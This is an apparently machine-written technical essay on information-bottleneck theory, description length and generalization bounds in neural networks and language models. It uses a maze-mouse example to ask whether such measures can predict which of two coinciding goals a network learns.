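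They also object to the theoretical argument. Even if diffusion makes the weights as random as low error allows, that randomness is variation in the weights between training runs, whereas the uncertainty in $I(X;T)$ is about which input produced a given activation in one trained network. There is no general reason why a typical set of weights drawn from a very random distribution should leave the input uncertain.

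### Compression and good generalization

If compression caused good generalization, networks that compress should tend to do better on new examples than networks that don't. Saxe and colleagues looked for exceptions in linear networks, which have no activation function. With random inputs from a bell curve and a fixed amount of noise assumed for the measurement, a formula gives the mutual information exactly, with no bins:

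$$I(T;X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{|\bar{W}\bar{W}^{\top} + \sigma^2 I|}{|\sigma^2 I|}$$

Here $\bar{W}$ is the combined weight matrix from the input to the layer, $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise, $I$ on the right is the identity matrix, and the vertical bars denote determinants. The true error on new examples also has an exact formula. One linear network generalized well and another overfitted badly, and neither compressed. Saxe and colleagues also trained tanh networks on 30% of the patterns, and these overfitted but still compressed. Networks can therefore generalize well or badly whether or not they compress.

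Goldfeld and colleagues found a similar split in their noisy tanh networks. The ordinary version compressed and reached 97% accuracy on test patterns, but its test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200 while two of its layers were still compressing. Another version, trained with a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to rotations, hardly compressed. Its test loss did not rise, and it reached 98% accuracy. A network can therefore generalize well with very little compression. The penalty may have improved generalization by itself, though, so we can't conclude from this comparison that compression does harm.

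Jacobsen and colleagues showed the same thing on a much harder task, using reversible image classifiers that performed as well as an ordinary network. Each basic step splits the activations into two halves and adds a function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same function undoes the step exactly, however complicated the function is, so the layers can't lose information about the image. Geiger concludes that a minimal representation, meaning one with low $I(X;T)$, is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization in deterministic networks.

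Some evidence does link compression to generalization. Chelombiev and colleagues found that compression in the output layer correlated with test accuracy across initializations, though they found no significant correlation for the hidden layers. The output-layer correlation is unsurprising, because an output layer compresses when the network becomes confident and sends nearly every input to one of a few extreme answers. They also found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, made ReLU networks compress and stopped them from overfitting, but the penalty could have caused the two effects separately.

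de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, studied grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to do well on new ones. They trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the architecture behind language models, on tasks such as division modulo 96. On that task the training error vanished after about 5,000 steps, and information about the input began to fall at around the same time. It stopped falling at around 100,000 steps, when test accuracy reached its maximum. A second task showed the same alignment at later times. This fits the original story better than most of the evidence from the 2017 task. But many things change in a network during grokking, and alignment in two tasks doesn't reveal which of them produces the improvement.

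Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on a task in which 30 of the inputs determined the answer and the other 70 were noise. The network's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose briefly and then fell, while its information about the 30 relevant ones increased. The total, $I(X;T)$, didn't fall, and there was no separate compression phase, because the network shed the irrelevant inputs while it was fitting the task. This case supports the intuition behind the bottleneck, that a network has to ignore irrelevant inputs. But the effect is visible only if you know which inputs are irrelevant and measure the information about them separately.

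### Being on the optimal curve

The theory also held that trained layers end up on the optimal trade-off curve, each at its own balance between compression and prediction. Kolchinsky and colleagues raise three problems with this claim for tasks in which every input has exactly one correct label. These problems are unrelated to infinite information or estimators.

The first concerns $\beta$, the weight on label information. In the die example, the parity minimizes the objective for every $\beta$ above 1, and the constant minimizes it for every $\beta$ below 1. At exactly 1, every point on the diagonal part of the curve minimizes it. Varying $\beta$ therefore doesn't produce a series of increasingly detailed representations.

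They also show that the curve contains trivial solutions at every point. For example, a representation could report the parity on a random half of the rolls and leave a blank on the rest. It carries half a bit of information about the roll and half a bit about the parity, so it lies exactly on the curve. That makes it optimal in the bottleneck sense, but it is not a useful summary of the die.

Lastly, if a network with several layers makes almost no errors, every layer must have almost all the information about the label. The layers can differ in how much they compress, but they can't trade prediction for compression as the theory proposed. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that all three problems persist approximately when the input almost determines the label, as it did in the 2017 task, where the labels were slightly random.

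### Two phases in language models

For several years the debate concerned small classifiers. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, took it to language models with billions of weights. Binning every neuron separately would need far too much memory at that scale, so they used a cheaper method called soft entropy. It works on the activations that a model computes for each token, a word or piece of a word, in 10,000 samples of web text:

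1. Rescale each activation vector to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
2. Choose 100 random reference directions, and give each activation a set of shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for the reference directions it lies closest to.
3. Average the shares over all tokens in a layer and compute the entropy of the result. A high value means that the activations point in many different directions.
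4. Repeat this for the activations that belong to one particular token, such as "the", and subtract the average entropy within tokens from the overall entropy.

The difference is the estimate of $I(X;T)$, where $X$ is the current token. If the activations for "the" all point one way and those for "cat" another, the entropy within each token is low and the estimate is high. The estimate of $I(T;Y)$ uses the text that follows instead of the current token. Conklin and colleagues divide the information about the following text by the information about the input, and treat a ratio near 1 as close to optimal compression.

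They applied the method to versions of OLMo2, a family of open models, saved at different points in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. In the 7-billion-weight model, information about the following text first increased. Then information about the input fell, and the model moved towards the bound. This shift happened as the prediction loss began to level off, much as in 2017. The 32-billion-weight model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-weight model completed the expansion but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound.

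Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Models with a ratio closer to 1 tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.52. Information about the current token had a correlation of −0.38 with the scores, and information about the following text had essentially no correlation with them. The ratio, computed from general web text, therefore correlates with performance on tests that were not used to compute it. Most measurements on the information plane have not achieved this.

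### What the language-model measurement leaves out

Step 1 discards the length of every activation vector, and step 2 blurs its direction. The result depends on how the directions cluster, so Geiger's warning about geometry applies here too. Conklin and colleagues claim only to provide estimates that allow comparison on the same data, not to measure the entropy of a model's true distribution of activations. The two phases in the 7-billion-weight model still appeared when the number of reference directions was cut from 100 to 50, and they also appeared on two other sets of text.

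A more serious limitation is that most of the results count only the current token as input, and none counts more than four tokens, although the models take in up to 512 tokens of context. A model could therefore appear to lose information about its input when it is really replacing information about the current token with information about earlier text. Conklin and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Higher-scoring models devoted a smaller share of their measured information to the current token and a larger share to the two or three tokens before it. But the estimates for sequences of three and four tokens also fell late in training, which counts against the explanation.

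Longer sequences create another problem because most four-token sequences are rare, and many occur only once in a sample. When a sequence occurs only once, the four tokens before a point in the text identify a single activation, and so do the four tokens after it. The two estimates then approach the same value, so their ratio approaches 1 regardless of what the model has learned. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are noisy, and some of them violate the bound.

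The bound is looser than the true optimal curve. It is the diagonal on which a representation has as much information about the following text as about the input. When each input has one correct label, the optimal curve follows the diagonal up to the corner. But the next word in a text is rarely certain, so the true curve can lie below the diagonal. Conklin and colleagues could not compute the true curve for the largest vocabularies, so they used the diagonal for every model. Closeness to the diagonal doesn't establish that a model is optimally compressed. It also doesn't show that the model has found a good summary of its text, because random mixtures of trivial representations can lie along the same diagonal.

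The pattern across model sizes is also less consistent than the OLMo2 results suggest. In Pythia, another open family, the model with 1.4 billion weights went through both phases, while the one with 6.9 billion was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger model had seen too little text, which may well be true. But they explain the OLMo2 exception by model size and the Pythia exception by the amount of data, in both cases after seeing the result. Nobody has yet given a rule for predicting which models will compress.

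Large models also keep much information about their input that they don't need. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, gave three vision-language models a picture and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. They trained simple classifiers to read other facts about the picture from the models' activations. At the best layer, the classifiers recovered almost all the tested facts with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and the number of objects that the question never mentioned. The position of the object the question asked about was harder to recover.

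Even the final scores for possible next words revealed details that the question hadn't asked about. The two top scores, for "yes" and "no", mostly reflected things that affected the answer, but from a longer list of scores, Fedzechkina and colleagues could reliably tell what the sphere was made of and how large it was. Since a model computes these scores from its last layer, the last layer must have kept that information. They point out that keeping it may be useful in a general-purpose model, because the next question could be about anything.

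This is consistent with the measurements on OLMo2, because activations can cluster less by current token and still contain enough fine detail to reconstruct most of the input. A language model without added noise is deterministic, so Geiger's argument suggests that it will usually map different texts to different activations. The soft-entropy estimate can support the claim that the broad directions of activations become less tied to the current token late in training, at least in some models, but not the stronger conclusion that the model has erased everything irrelevant to its task.

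The result for the 47 models counts as a measured correlation under the four grades set out earlier. The models differ in size, training data and training recipe, and any of these could affect both the ratio and the scores. The finding of two phases is closer to a prediction made in advance, because Tishby and Zaslavsky described compression towards the bound in 2015. But they did not specify this estimator or predict which models would be exceptions.

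All of these results measure capability, and none compares candidate goals. Even among the six benchmarks, the ratio had almost no correlation (0.07) with scores for following instructions. Conklin and colleagues did find that those scores rose with "preference information", a measure of how differently a model represents answers that people preferred and those they rejected. In the Llama family, training models to follow instructions after pre-training increased preference information but hardly changed the amount of information about the input. The measure of compression therefore barely changed during the stage in which developers do most to shape a model's behaviour.

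## Whether mutual information can tell two goals apart

The argument that the cheese and the corner tie on the information plane applies generally to goals that coincide throughout training. Let B be the feature the developers want a network to use and A the proxy. For the mouse, B could be the side the cheese is on, left or right, and A the side the corner is on.

1. A and B have the same value in every training example.
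2. The mutual information between two variables depends only on how often each combination of their values occurs. What the values stand for, and how hard they are to compute, makes no difference.
3. A layer that encodes A and a layer that encodes B in the same format therefore have identical activations on every training example, so they have the same $I(X;T)$ and the same $I(T;Y)$.
4. The information bottleneck ranks layers by these two numbers alone, so it ranks the two layers equally for every $\beta$.
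5. When the cheese and the corner are on opposite sides, the two layers send the mouse in opposite directions.

The bottleneck therefore gives no prediction about which way the mouse will go. The same is true of any other statistic of the layer's activations on the training examples, including how tightly they cluster. In practice, premise 1 is the weakest, because many real proxies occasionally fail during training. Many remedies for shortcuts (features that predict the label in training but not reliably elsewhere) depend on those failures. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) points out that methods that reweight the training examples need some examples where the shortcut is absent or misleading.

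### The two cases in bits

Suppose left and right are each the correct move in half the training mazes, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. If A and B both always match the label, a layer that encodes either one carries 1 bit of information about the input and 1 bit about the label. The bottleneck objective, $I(X;T) - \beta I(T;Y)$, is therefore $1-\beta$ for both. A layer that encodes both features gets the same score, because the second feature repeats the first. A copy of the label, like the parity of the die, is optimal for every $\beta$ above 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that the same is true of any one-to-one renaming of the label's values, so A and B tie for the best possible score.

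Now suppose that B always matches the label but A matches it only 95% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. A's information about the label falls to

$$1 + 0.95\log_2 0.95 + 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.71 \text{ bits}$$

| The layer encodes | $I(X;T)$ | $I(T;Y)$ | Objective at $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0.71 | −0.43 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| both | 1.29 | 1 | −0.71 |

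Lower is better, so the bottleneck favours a layer that keeps B and drops A. Experiments can test this prediction.

### What networks do

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, tested the case where the two features coincide exactly. They stacked two small pictures from different datasets so that either picture alone determined the label. For example, each handwritten digit always appeared above the same type of garment. They treated the lower picture as the intended feature, trained a ResNet-18 image classifier, and then blanked out the upper picture. Accuracy on the garments fell to 51%, about chance, when the upper pictures in training had been digits, but was 99% when they had been photographs of aeroplanes and cars.

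They had ranked the datasets by prediction depth, the number of layers after which the output of a simple classifier applied to the network's activations stops changing. The digits had an average depth of 2.2, the garments 3.9 and the photographs 6.8. The two pictures were tied on mutual information in all six pairings they tried, but in five of them the network relied almost entirely on the picture with the lower depth. In the sixth, which had the smallest difference in depth, the four training runs varied widely.

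Networks can prefer a less reliable feature if it is easier to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, the share of examples in which it matches the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. Their artificial inputs contained two features, each multiplied by an amplification factor and added along its own random direction. The intended feature had a predictivity of 90%, so its sign gives 0.53 bits about the label, while a shortcut with a predictivity of 85% gives only 0.39 bits. When they amplified the shortcut 64 times as much as the intended feature, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. With enough amplification, networks can prefer the less predictive feature. The mutual information stays the same throughout because amplification is reversible.

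The effect was larger in deeper networks and small in linear ones. For very wide two-layer ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$. Here $a$ is the amplification and $\mu$, which rises with predictivity, measures how far apart the feature places the two classes. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to $\mu$ of 1.28 and 1.04, so about 24% more amplification would make the network more sensitive to the shortcut than to the other feature. The proof assumes much less noise than these predictivities imply, so the figure is only illustrative.

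More data can bring networks closer to what the bottleneck favours. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used features that depend on whether a hidden half of a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Without noise, such a feature carries 1 bit of information about the label at any string length, but longer strings are harder to learn. One feature used 8 bits and had a predictivity of 85%, while the other varied in length and predictivity. With at least 80,000 training examples, both a small transformer and a fully connected network learned to use the more predictive feature in every setting. But with 8,000 examples and five easy features that were each right only 60% of the time, both networks struggled to use a perfectly reliable feature when its string was long enough.

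Networks trained on real images can show a similar bias. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers of tissue slides, fabrics and terrain relied mainly on coarse variation such as shading, although finer detail predicted the label better. Removing the coarse variation from both training and test images raised ordinary test accuracy by up to 10%, and accuracy under some out-of-distribution conditions by up to 40%. The networks improved even though filtering an image can't add information about the label and probably removes some.

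### Limiting the decoder

The most natural reply is that mutual information assumes an unlimited decoder. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. They define usable information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors:

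$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$$

The first term is the lowest average code length for $Y$ that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve without seeing $X$, and the second is the lowest after seeing $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller $\mathcal{V}$, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

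Suppose A is the colour of one pixel, black or white, and B is whether two other pixels match. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers, A's pixel has 1 bit of usable information about the label and B's pair has none, because neither pixel in the pair predicts the label on its own. Now let $\mathcal{V}$ contain only predictors that check whether neighbouring pixels match. B's pair then has 1 bit, and A's pixel has none if its neighbour is random. Which feature has more usable information depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, much as which of two descriptions is shorter can depend on the programming language.

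Even with a limited decoder, usable information can't distinguish A from B as long as they coincide, because predicting either one from the whole image is the same task. The measure separates them only if someone first isolates the part of the input that contains each feature. Murali and colleagues did this by measuring depth on each dataset separately. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that a shortcut that lowers a dataset's average depth also raises the usable information for the kind of image network they studied.

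A forecaster must also be able to choose the decoder before training. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured how much usable information linear decoders could extract about 10,000 features from the successive layers of an image classifier. Features readable from early layers, such as patches of sky, tended to influence the trained network's decisions more than features readable only from later layers, such as whiskers. But this pattern had not yet appeared after the first pass through the training data, and the most important features became readable from earlier layers as training went on. Those features may therefore have become readable early because the network used them. A measurement of the trained network can't show which came first, and it comes too late to use in a forecast.

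### Noise and architecture

Another reply is that real layers don't store all features equally well. Suppose noise inside a layer flips the stored value of B 5% of the time, while A is a stronger signal and is stored without error. Both features match the label perfectly in the input, but a layer that stores B has only 0.71 bits about the input and 0.71 about the label. At $\beta = 2$ its score is −0.71 and A's is −1, so the bottleneck favours A, the proxy. The network could protect B by using larger weights, but training might need many more steps to reach them, and a penalty on large weights would discourage them. Signal strength relative to noise therefore breaks the tie, and it depends on the network and on the scale of its inputs.

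A network's architecture can make a feature unavailable to it. In an example from Murali and colleagues, a network has to tell even digits from odd ones, and a white patch appears in one corner for even digits and in another for odd. A fully connected network can learn to use the patch's position, but a network that processes each piece of the image separately and ignores its location can't, so it has to learn the digits. Both networks have the same training data, and therefore the same mutual information.

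### Imposing a bottleneck

Developers can also add compression to the training objective. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) analyses an example much like the 95% case above. The two features have equal entropy, but only the intended one predicts the label without error. Among the representations that allow error-free prediction, the compression term, an information bottleneck, selects the one that drops the shortcut. On a related artificial task with three training environments, ordinary training gave a 42% error rate on new data, and adding the bottleneck reduced it to zero. If the shortcut had never been wrong in training, both features would have satisfied the objective equally.

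Compression can also favour the wrong feature. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label depends, with some noise, on whether two intended bits differ, but a single shortcut bit matches the label more often than that rule does. The intended feature takes 2 bits to store and the shortcut takes 1, so the bottleneck excludes the intended feature. In a class of linear problems, a clean gap between the two classes in the training data lets more than one boundary fit. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can then guarantee the best possible accuracy in every new environment.

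The objective used in training replaces entropy with the variance of the network's output, because entropy is hard to optimize. Halving the output cuts its variance to a quarter without losing any information, so the penalty increases with the output's scale, which does not affect mutual information.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of goals. It applies a bottleneck to reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a chatbot's answers and then supply the reward for further training. Ordinary reward models may learn, for instance, to favour longer answers. The paper's method encodes each answer as a probability distribution over codes and penalizes that distribution's divergence from a fixed bell curve. The average penalty is at least as large as the mutual information between answers and codes,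 and the excess measures how far the overall distribution of codes diverges from the bell curve.

With GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama2-7B chatbot trained with this reward model beat one trained with a standard reward model in 58.5% of comparisons on a set of helpfulness prompts and lost in 13.9%. This supports the claim that the bottleneck removes some features that people don't care about. But if people had preferred the longer answer in every training comparison, a code for length and a code for quality could have scored the same.

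### Whether the added cost does the predicting

These replies add some cost of extracting or storing a feature. If $C$ is that cost and $\lambda$ is its weight, the objective becomes

$$I(X;T) - \beta I(T;Y) + \lambda C$$

When A and B coincide, the information terms are equal, and the feature with the lower $C$ wins. In the 95% case, A wins if $\lambda(C_B - C_A)$ exceeds about $0.29\beta$. Mutual information limits how much larger $\lambda C$ can be for the better predictor if it is still to win, but it determines neither $C$ nor $\lambda$. A compression theory can use code length as $C$, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) does.

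The difficulty of learning a feature doesn't seem to depend on the feature alone. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label. The difficulty also depends on the training procedure. With a fixed number of training steps, Paren's transformer reliably learned a feature spread over 16 bits from 8,000 repeated examples, but it failed on anything longer than 10 bits when every example was new. The fully connected network generally improved with more data. A forecaster would therefore have to measure the difficulty for the particular architecture, dataset and training budget.

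Such measurements can have some predictive value. Murali and colleagues computed their depth ranking from each dataset separately, so it could have been used to predict the results on the stacked pictures, though only for six pairings and one kind of network. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a finding by Lovering and colleagues that two things predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned language model: how easily a decoder can extract the feature after pre-training, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. The first can be measured before fine-tuning begins.

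Researchers could make a comparable forecast for the mouse using mazes where the cheese and the corner are on different sides. They could test how easily a small decoder learns to tell from the mouse's view which side each is on, and predict that the agent will pursue the one that is easier to locate. They could do this without running the trained agent, but only if they had already thought of both goals and had mazes that separate them.

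## Description length and what it explains about generalization

Description length is one quantity that might distinguish two features with equal mutual information. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured it by imagining a sender and a receiver who have the same inputs, such as a set of images. Only the sender has the labels, and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. A trained network that predicts the labels would reduce the number of bits needed for them, but the receiver doesn't have that network, so the message must convey it too.

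### Two-part, variational and prequential codes

In a two-part code, the sender first transmits the network's weights $\theta$ and then the labels, encoded with the network's predictions:

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_\theta(y_i|x_i)$$

Suppose the inputs are 1,000 mazes and the label is the correct first move, which is left half the time and right half the time. A plain list of the labels takes 1,000 bits. A rule that gives its preferred move a probability of 0.9, and is right in 900 mazes, encodes each correct label in 0.15 bits and each wrong one in 3.32 bits, for a total of 469 bits. If the rule takes 200 bits to write down, the whole message is 669 bits. A lookup table of all the answers would predict perfectly, but it would take 1,000 bits to send, the same as the plain list.

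In a variational code, the sender specifies the weights only as precisely as the task requires. Before training, the two sides agree on a probability distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, called a prior. Training then produces a narrower distribution $\beta$, and the length is

$$L_{\text{var}} = D(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_\theta(y_i|x_i)\Big]$$

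The first term measures how much $\beta$ narrows the prior $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a given weight, and $\beta$ is uniform over an interval of width 1/8 within that range, that weight adds 3 bits to the term.

In a prequential code, the sender never transmits the weights. The first $t_1$ labels go out as a plain list. Both sides then train the same network on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ classes, and $\hat\theta_s$ for the weights after training on the first $t_s$ labels, the length is

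$$L_{\text{preq}} = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} -\log_2 p_{\hat\theta_s}(y_i|x_i)$$

For the mazes, the first 100 labels might take 100 bits. If the next 300 labels take 0.6 bits each and the last 600 take 0.3 bits each, the total is 100 + 180 + 180 = 460 bits. The receiver needs only the training program and its random seed.

### How well the codes compress

Blier and Ollivier compared the codes on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The figures for the two-part code leave out the bits needed to encode the labels given the network, so the true totals are higher.

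| Code | MNIST, bits | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10, bits | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8.6 million | 98.4% | over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400,000 | 98.4% | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Two-part, few trainable numbers | over 9,280 | 90% | over 92,800 | 70% |
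| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the variational results are slightly worse, with 24,100 bits for MNIST.)

Under ordinary two-part codes, an accurate network appears to compress very poorly, because its weights take up far more space than the labels. Equally accurate networks appear to compress well when the prequential code is used instead. Even this code overstates the length needed, because a large network predicts badly when it has seen only a few examples. On CIFAR-10, letting the sender switch to whichever network was best at each stage cut the code length from 45,300 to 34,600 bits.

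The variational result is more surprising, because variational training directly minimizes the length of the variational code. Blier and Ollivier call the code's poor performance an open problem and suggest three possible causes. The optimization may not find the best $\beta$. The distributions they allowed, which treat every weight as independent, may fit the good solutions badly. Finally, the ideal Bayesian code, which the variational code approximates, may itself be longer than the prequential code. They doubt that the choice of prior is the cause, because several other priors gave similar results.

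Every length in the table is an upper bound, since a better code might exist. Two codes for the same digits differ in length by a factor of five, so a ranking of goals by measured length may reflect the weaknesses of the code. The prequential code is short exactly when a network trained on the earlier examples predicts the later ones well, so a short code shows that the network generalized but can't by itself explain why.

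### From a short description to a guarantee

There is a separate argument that a short description leads to good generalization. Take a rule chosen before anyone sees the data. The chance that its error on $n$ random examples falls short of its true error by more than $g$ is at most $e^{-2ng^2}$. If training picks the best of many rules, though, one of them may look good by luck. The remedy is to divide up an allowed failure probability $\delta$ in advance, giving a rule with a code of $L$ bits a share of $2^{-L}$. In a code where no codeword begins another, these shares add up to at most 1. With probability $1-\delta$, every rule then satisfies

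$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is the Occam bound. With $\delta$ at 5%, the 200-bit maze rule has a training error of 10% and a true error of at most 37%. With 10,000 mazes, that limit would be 18%. The lookup table has no training error, but its 1,000 bits give a limit of 59%, which researchers call vacuous because it is higher than the error rate from tossing a coin.

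PAC-Bayes bounds ("probably approximately correct", with a prior) extend this to a distribution $Q$ over rules. They replace $L\ln 2$ with the divergence of $Q$ from the prior, which also appears in the variational code. If many settings of the weights work equally well, the description doesn't have to specify one of them, and the bound gets tighter.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) draws on these bounds to recommend combining a flexible set of hypotheses with a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity. The mathematics supports the claim that a compressible network with low training error will generalize, but not the converse, since a network with no known short description may also generalize well.

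### The bounds in numbers

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) observed that noise added to one layer of a trained network shrinks as it passes through later layers. A layer that tolerates noise can also be described less precisely. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, they estimated how many parameters each layer effectively needs. Some later layers needed about 1% of their actual number, while the estimate for one early layer was almost six times its actual number. The estimates for the seven listed layers total about 4.2 million parameters, even ignoring constants, and the training set had 50,000 images. The bound is therefore vacuous, although the best comparable earlier estimate was around $10^{15}$. It also applies to the compressed network rather than the original.

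*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) guaranteed an error of at most 96.5% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Random guessing gives 99.9%. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) obtained much shorter descriptions by training networks along a limited number of random directions in weight space and rounding the result. Their MNIST network fitted into 0.38 kilobytes, with a guaranteed error of at most 11.6%. The guaranteed limits were 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and 93.5% for ImageNet, still far above the actual errors of good networks, which are around 7% on CIFAR-10.

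The bounds also depend on structure in the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, every bound rose to 100%. Networks can memorize shuffled labels, but a network that has done so must have a long description, because the labels are almost as incompressible as coin tosses. Lotfi and colleagues also got nearly the same bounds with and without batch noise (11.55% and 11.20% on MNIST), which is further evidence against the idea that networks generalize because of this noise.

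The Occam bound needs independent examples. The words in a document depend on one another, so when the bound is applied to a language model, each document counts as only one example. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) counted documents this way and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, using models with nearly a billion weights. But the models had to be compressed so much that they performed badly. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead treated each token as a data point, which gives far more examples.

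Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound. They define a complexity $\mathcal{C}$, which is roughly the description length of the model divided by the number of training tokens. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the gap between training loss and expected loss is at most

$$\mathcal{C}\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}} + \sqrt{2\mathcal{C}} + \text{loss added by rounding the weights}$$

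where $\Sigma$ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. In their typical case, a model has one weight for every 20 training tokens and 3 bits per weight, so $\mathcal{C}$ is about 1/9. The limit on the gap is then about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss itself is around 2 nats, and a bound would be vacuous at about 11. For models from the Pythia family, the bound improved with size, because both $\Sigma$ and the loss from rounding fell.

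Rounding gives every weight the same number of bits, whether or not it has learned anything. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by coding the training process. A student model generates candidate training examples from its own distribution, a teacher model picks one, and the student trains on it. The code records only the picks, which take few bits when the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's. Unlike a prequential code, it doesn't have to reproduce the exact training text, with all its unpredictable details. For language models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, the new code takes about 1 bit per weight and gives tighter bounds than 4-bit rounding would even if rounding didn't make the model worse. At equal loss, larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones, which is good evidence that the number of weights is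 a poor guide to how much a network has learned.

### The assumption behind every bound

All of these guarantees assume that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples. The token-level bounds are narrower because they cover only new draws of the next token in contexts from the training text.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, showed what happens without this assumption. They studied language models fine-tuned on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. By compressing the change in the weights, they guaranteed an accuracy within 6 to 11% of what the models achieved. They also derived a bound for tasks from a different distribution, but it requires labelled examples of those tasks. If nobody used these examples to choose the model, the description length no longer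 appears in the formula, which leaves only the usual margin of error for a test on a sample. A shorter description therefore does not improve the guarantee.

Suppose the rule "go to the corner" takes 50 bits to describe and "go to the cheese" takes 200, and the mouse would be right in 10,000 training mazes under either rule. The Occam bound limits the rules' error rates in further mazes of the same kind to 4% and 8%, but neither limit applies to mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The bound also doesn't predict which rule training will find, since it holds however the rule was selected, as Zhu and colleagues point out. To forecast the mouse's goal, a theory still has to specify the code that determines each rule's description length.

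### Code length as parameter volume

Urdshals and colleagues take the code from the network itself. If a large share of all possible weight settings give nearly the same predictions, someone can pick out those predictions with few bits, because the weights need little precision. With $V(\epsilon)$ for the volume of weight settings whose predictions are within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the desired ones, the code length is

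$$\log\frac{\text{volume of all weight settings}}{V(\epsilon)}$$

A solution that occupies one part in 1,024 of the weight space therefore takes 10 bits.

As the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. For example, if a network has two weights and the loss rises as $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings within the tolerance form a disc. Cutting the tolerance to a quarter cuts the disc's area to a quarter, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss rises as $w_1^2$ and $w_2$ makes no difference, the settings form a strip, and the same cut only halves its width, so $\lambda = 1/2$. In classical statistical models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks have many redundant directions, so $\lambda$ can be far smaller. The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies the same measure to the neighbourhood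 of one trained solution.

Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code exists whose redundancy, meaning its excess length over a code based on the true distribution, is

$$R_n = \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

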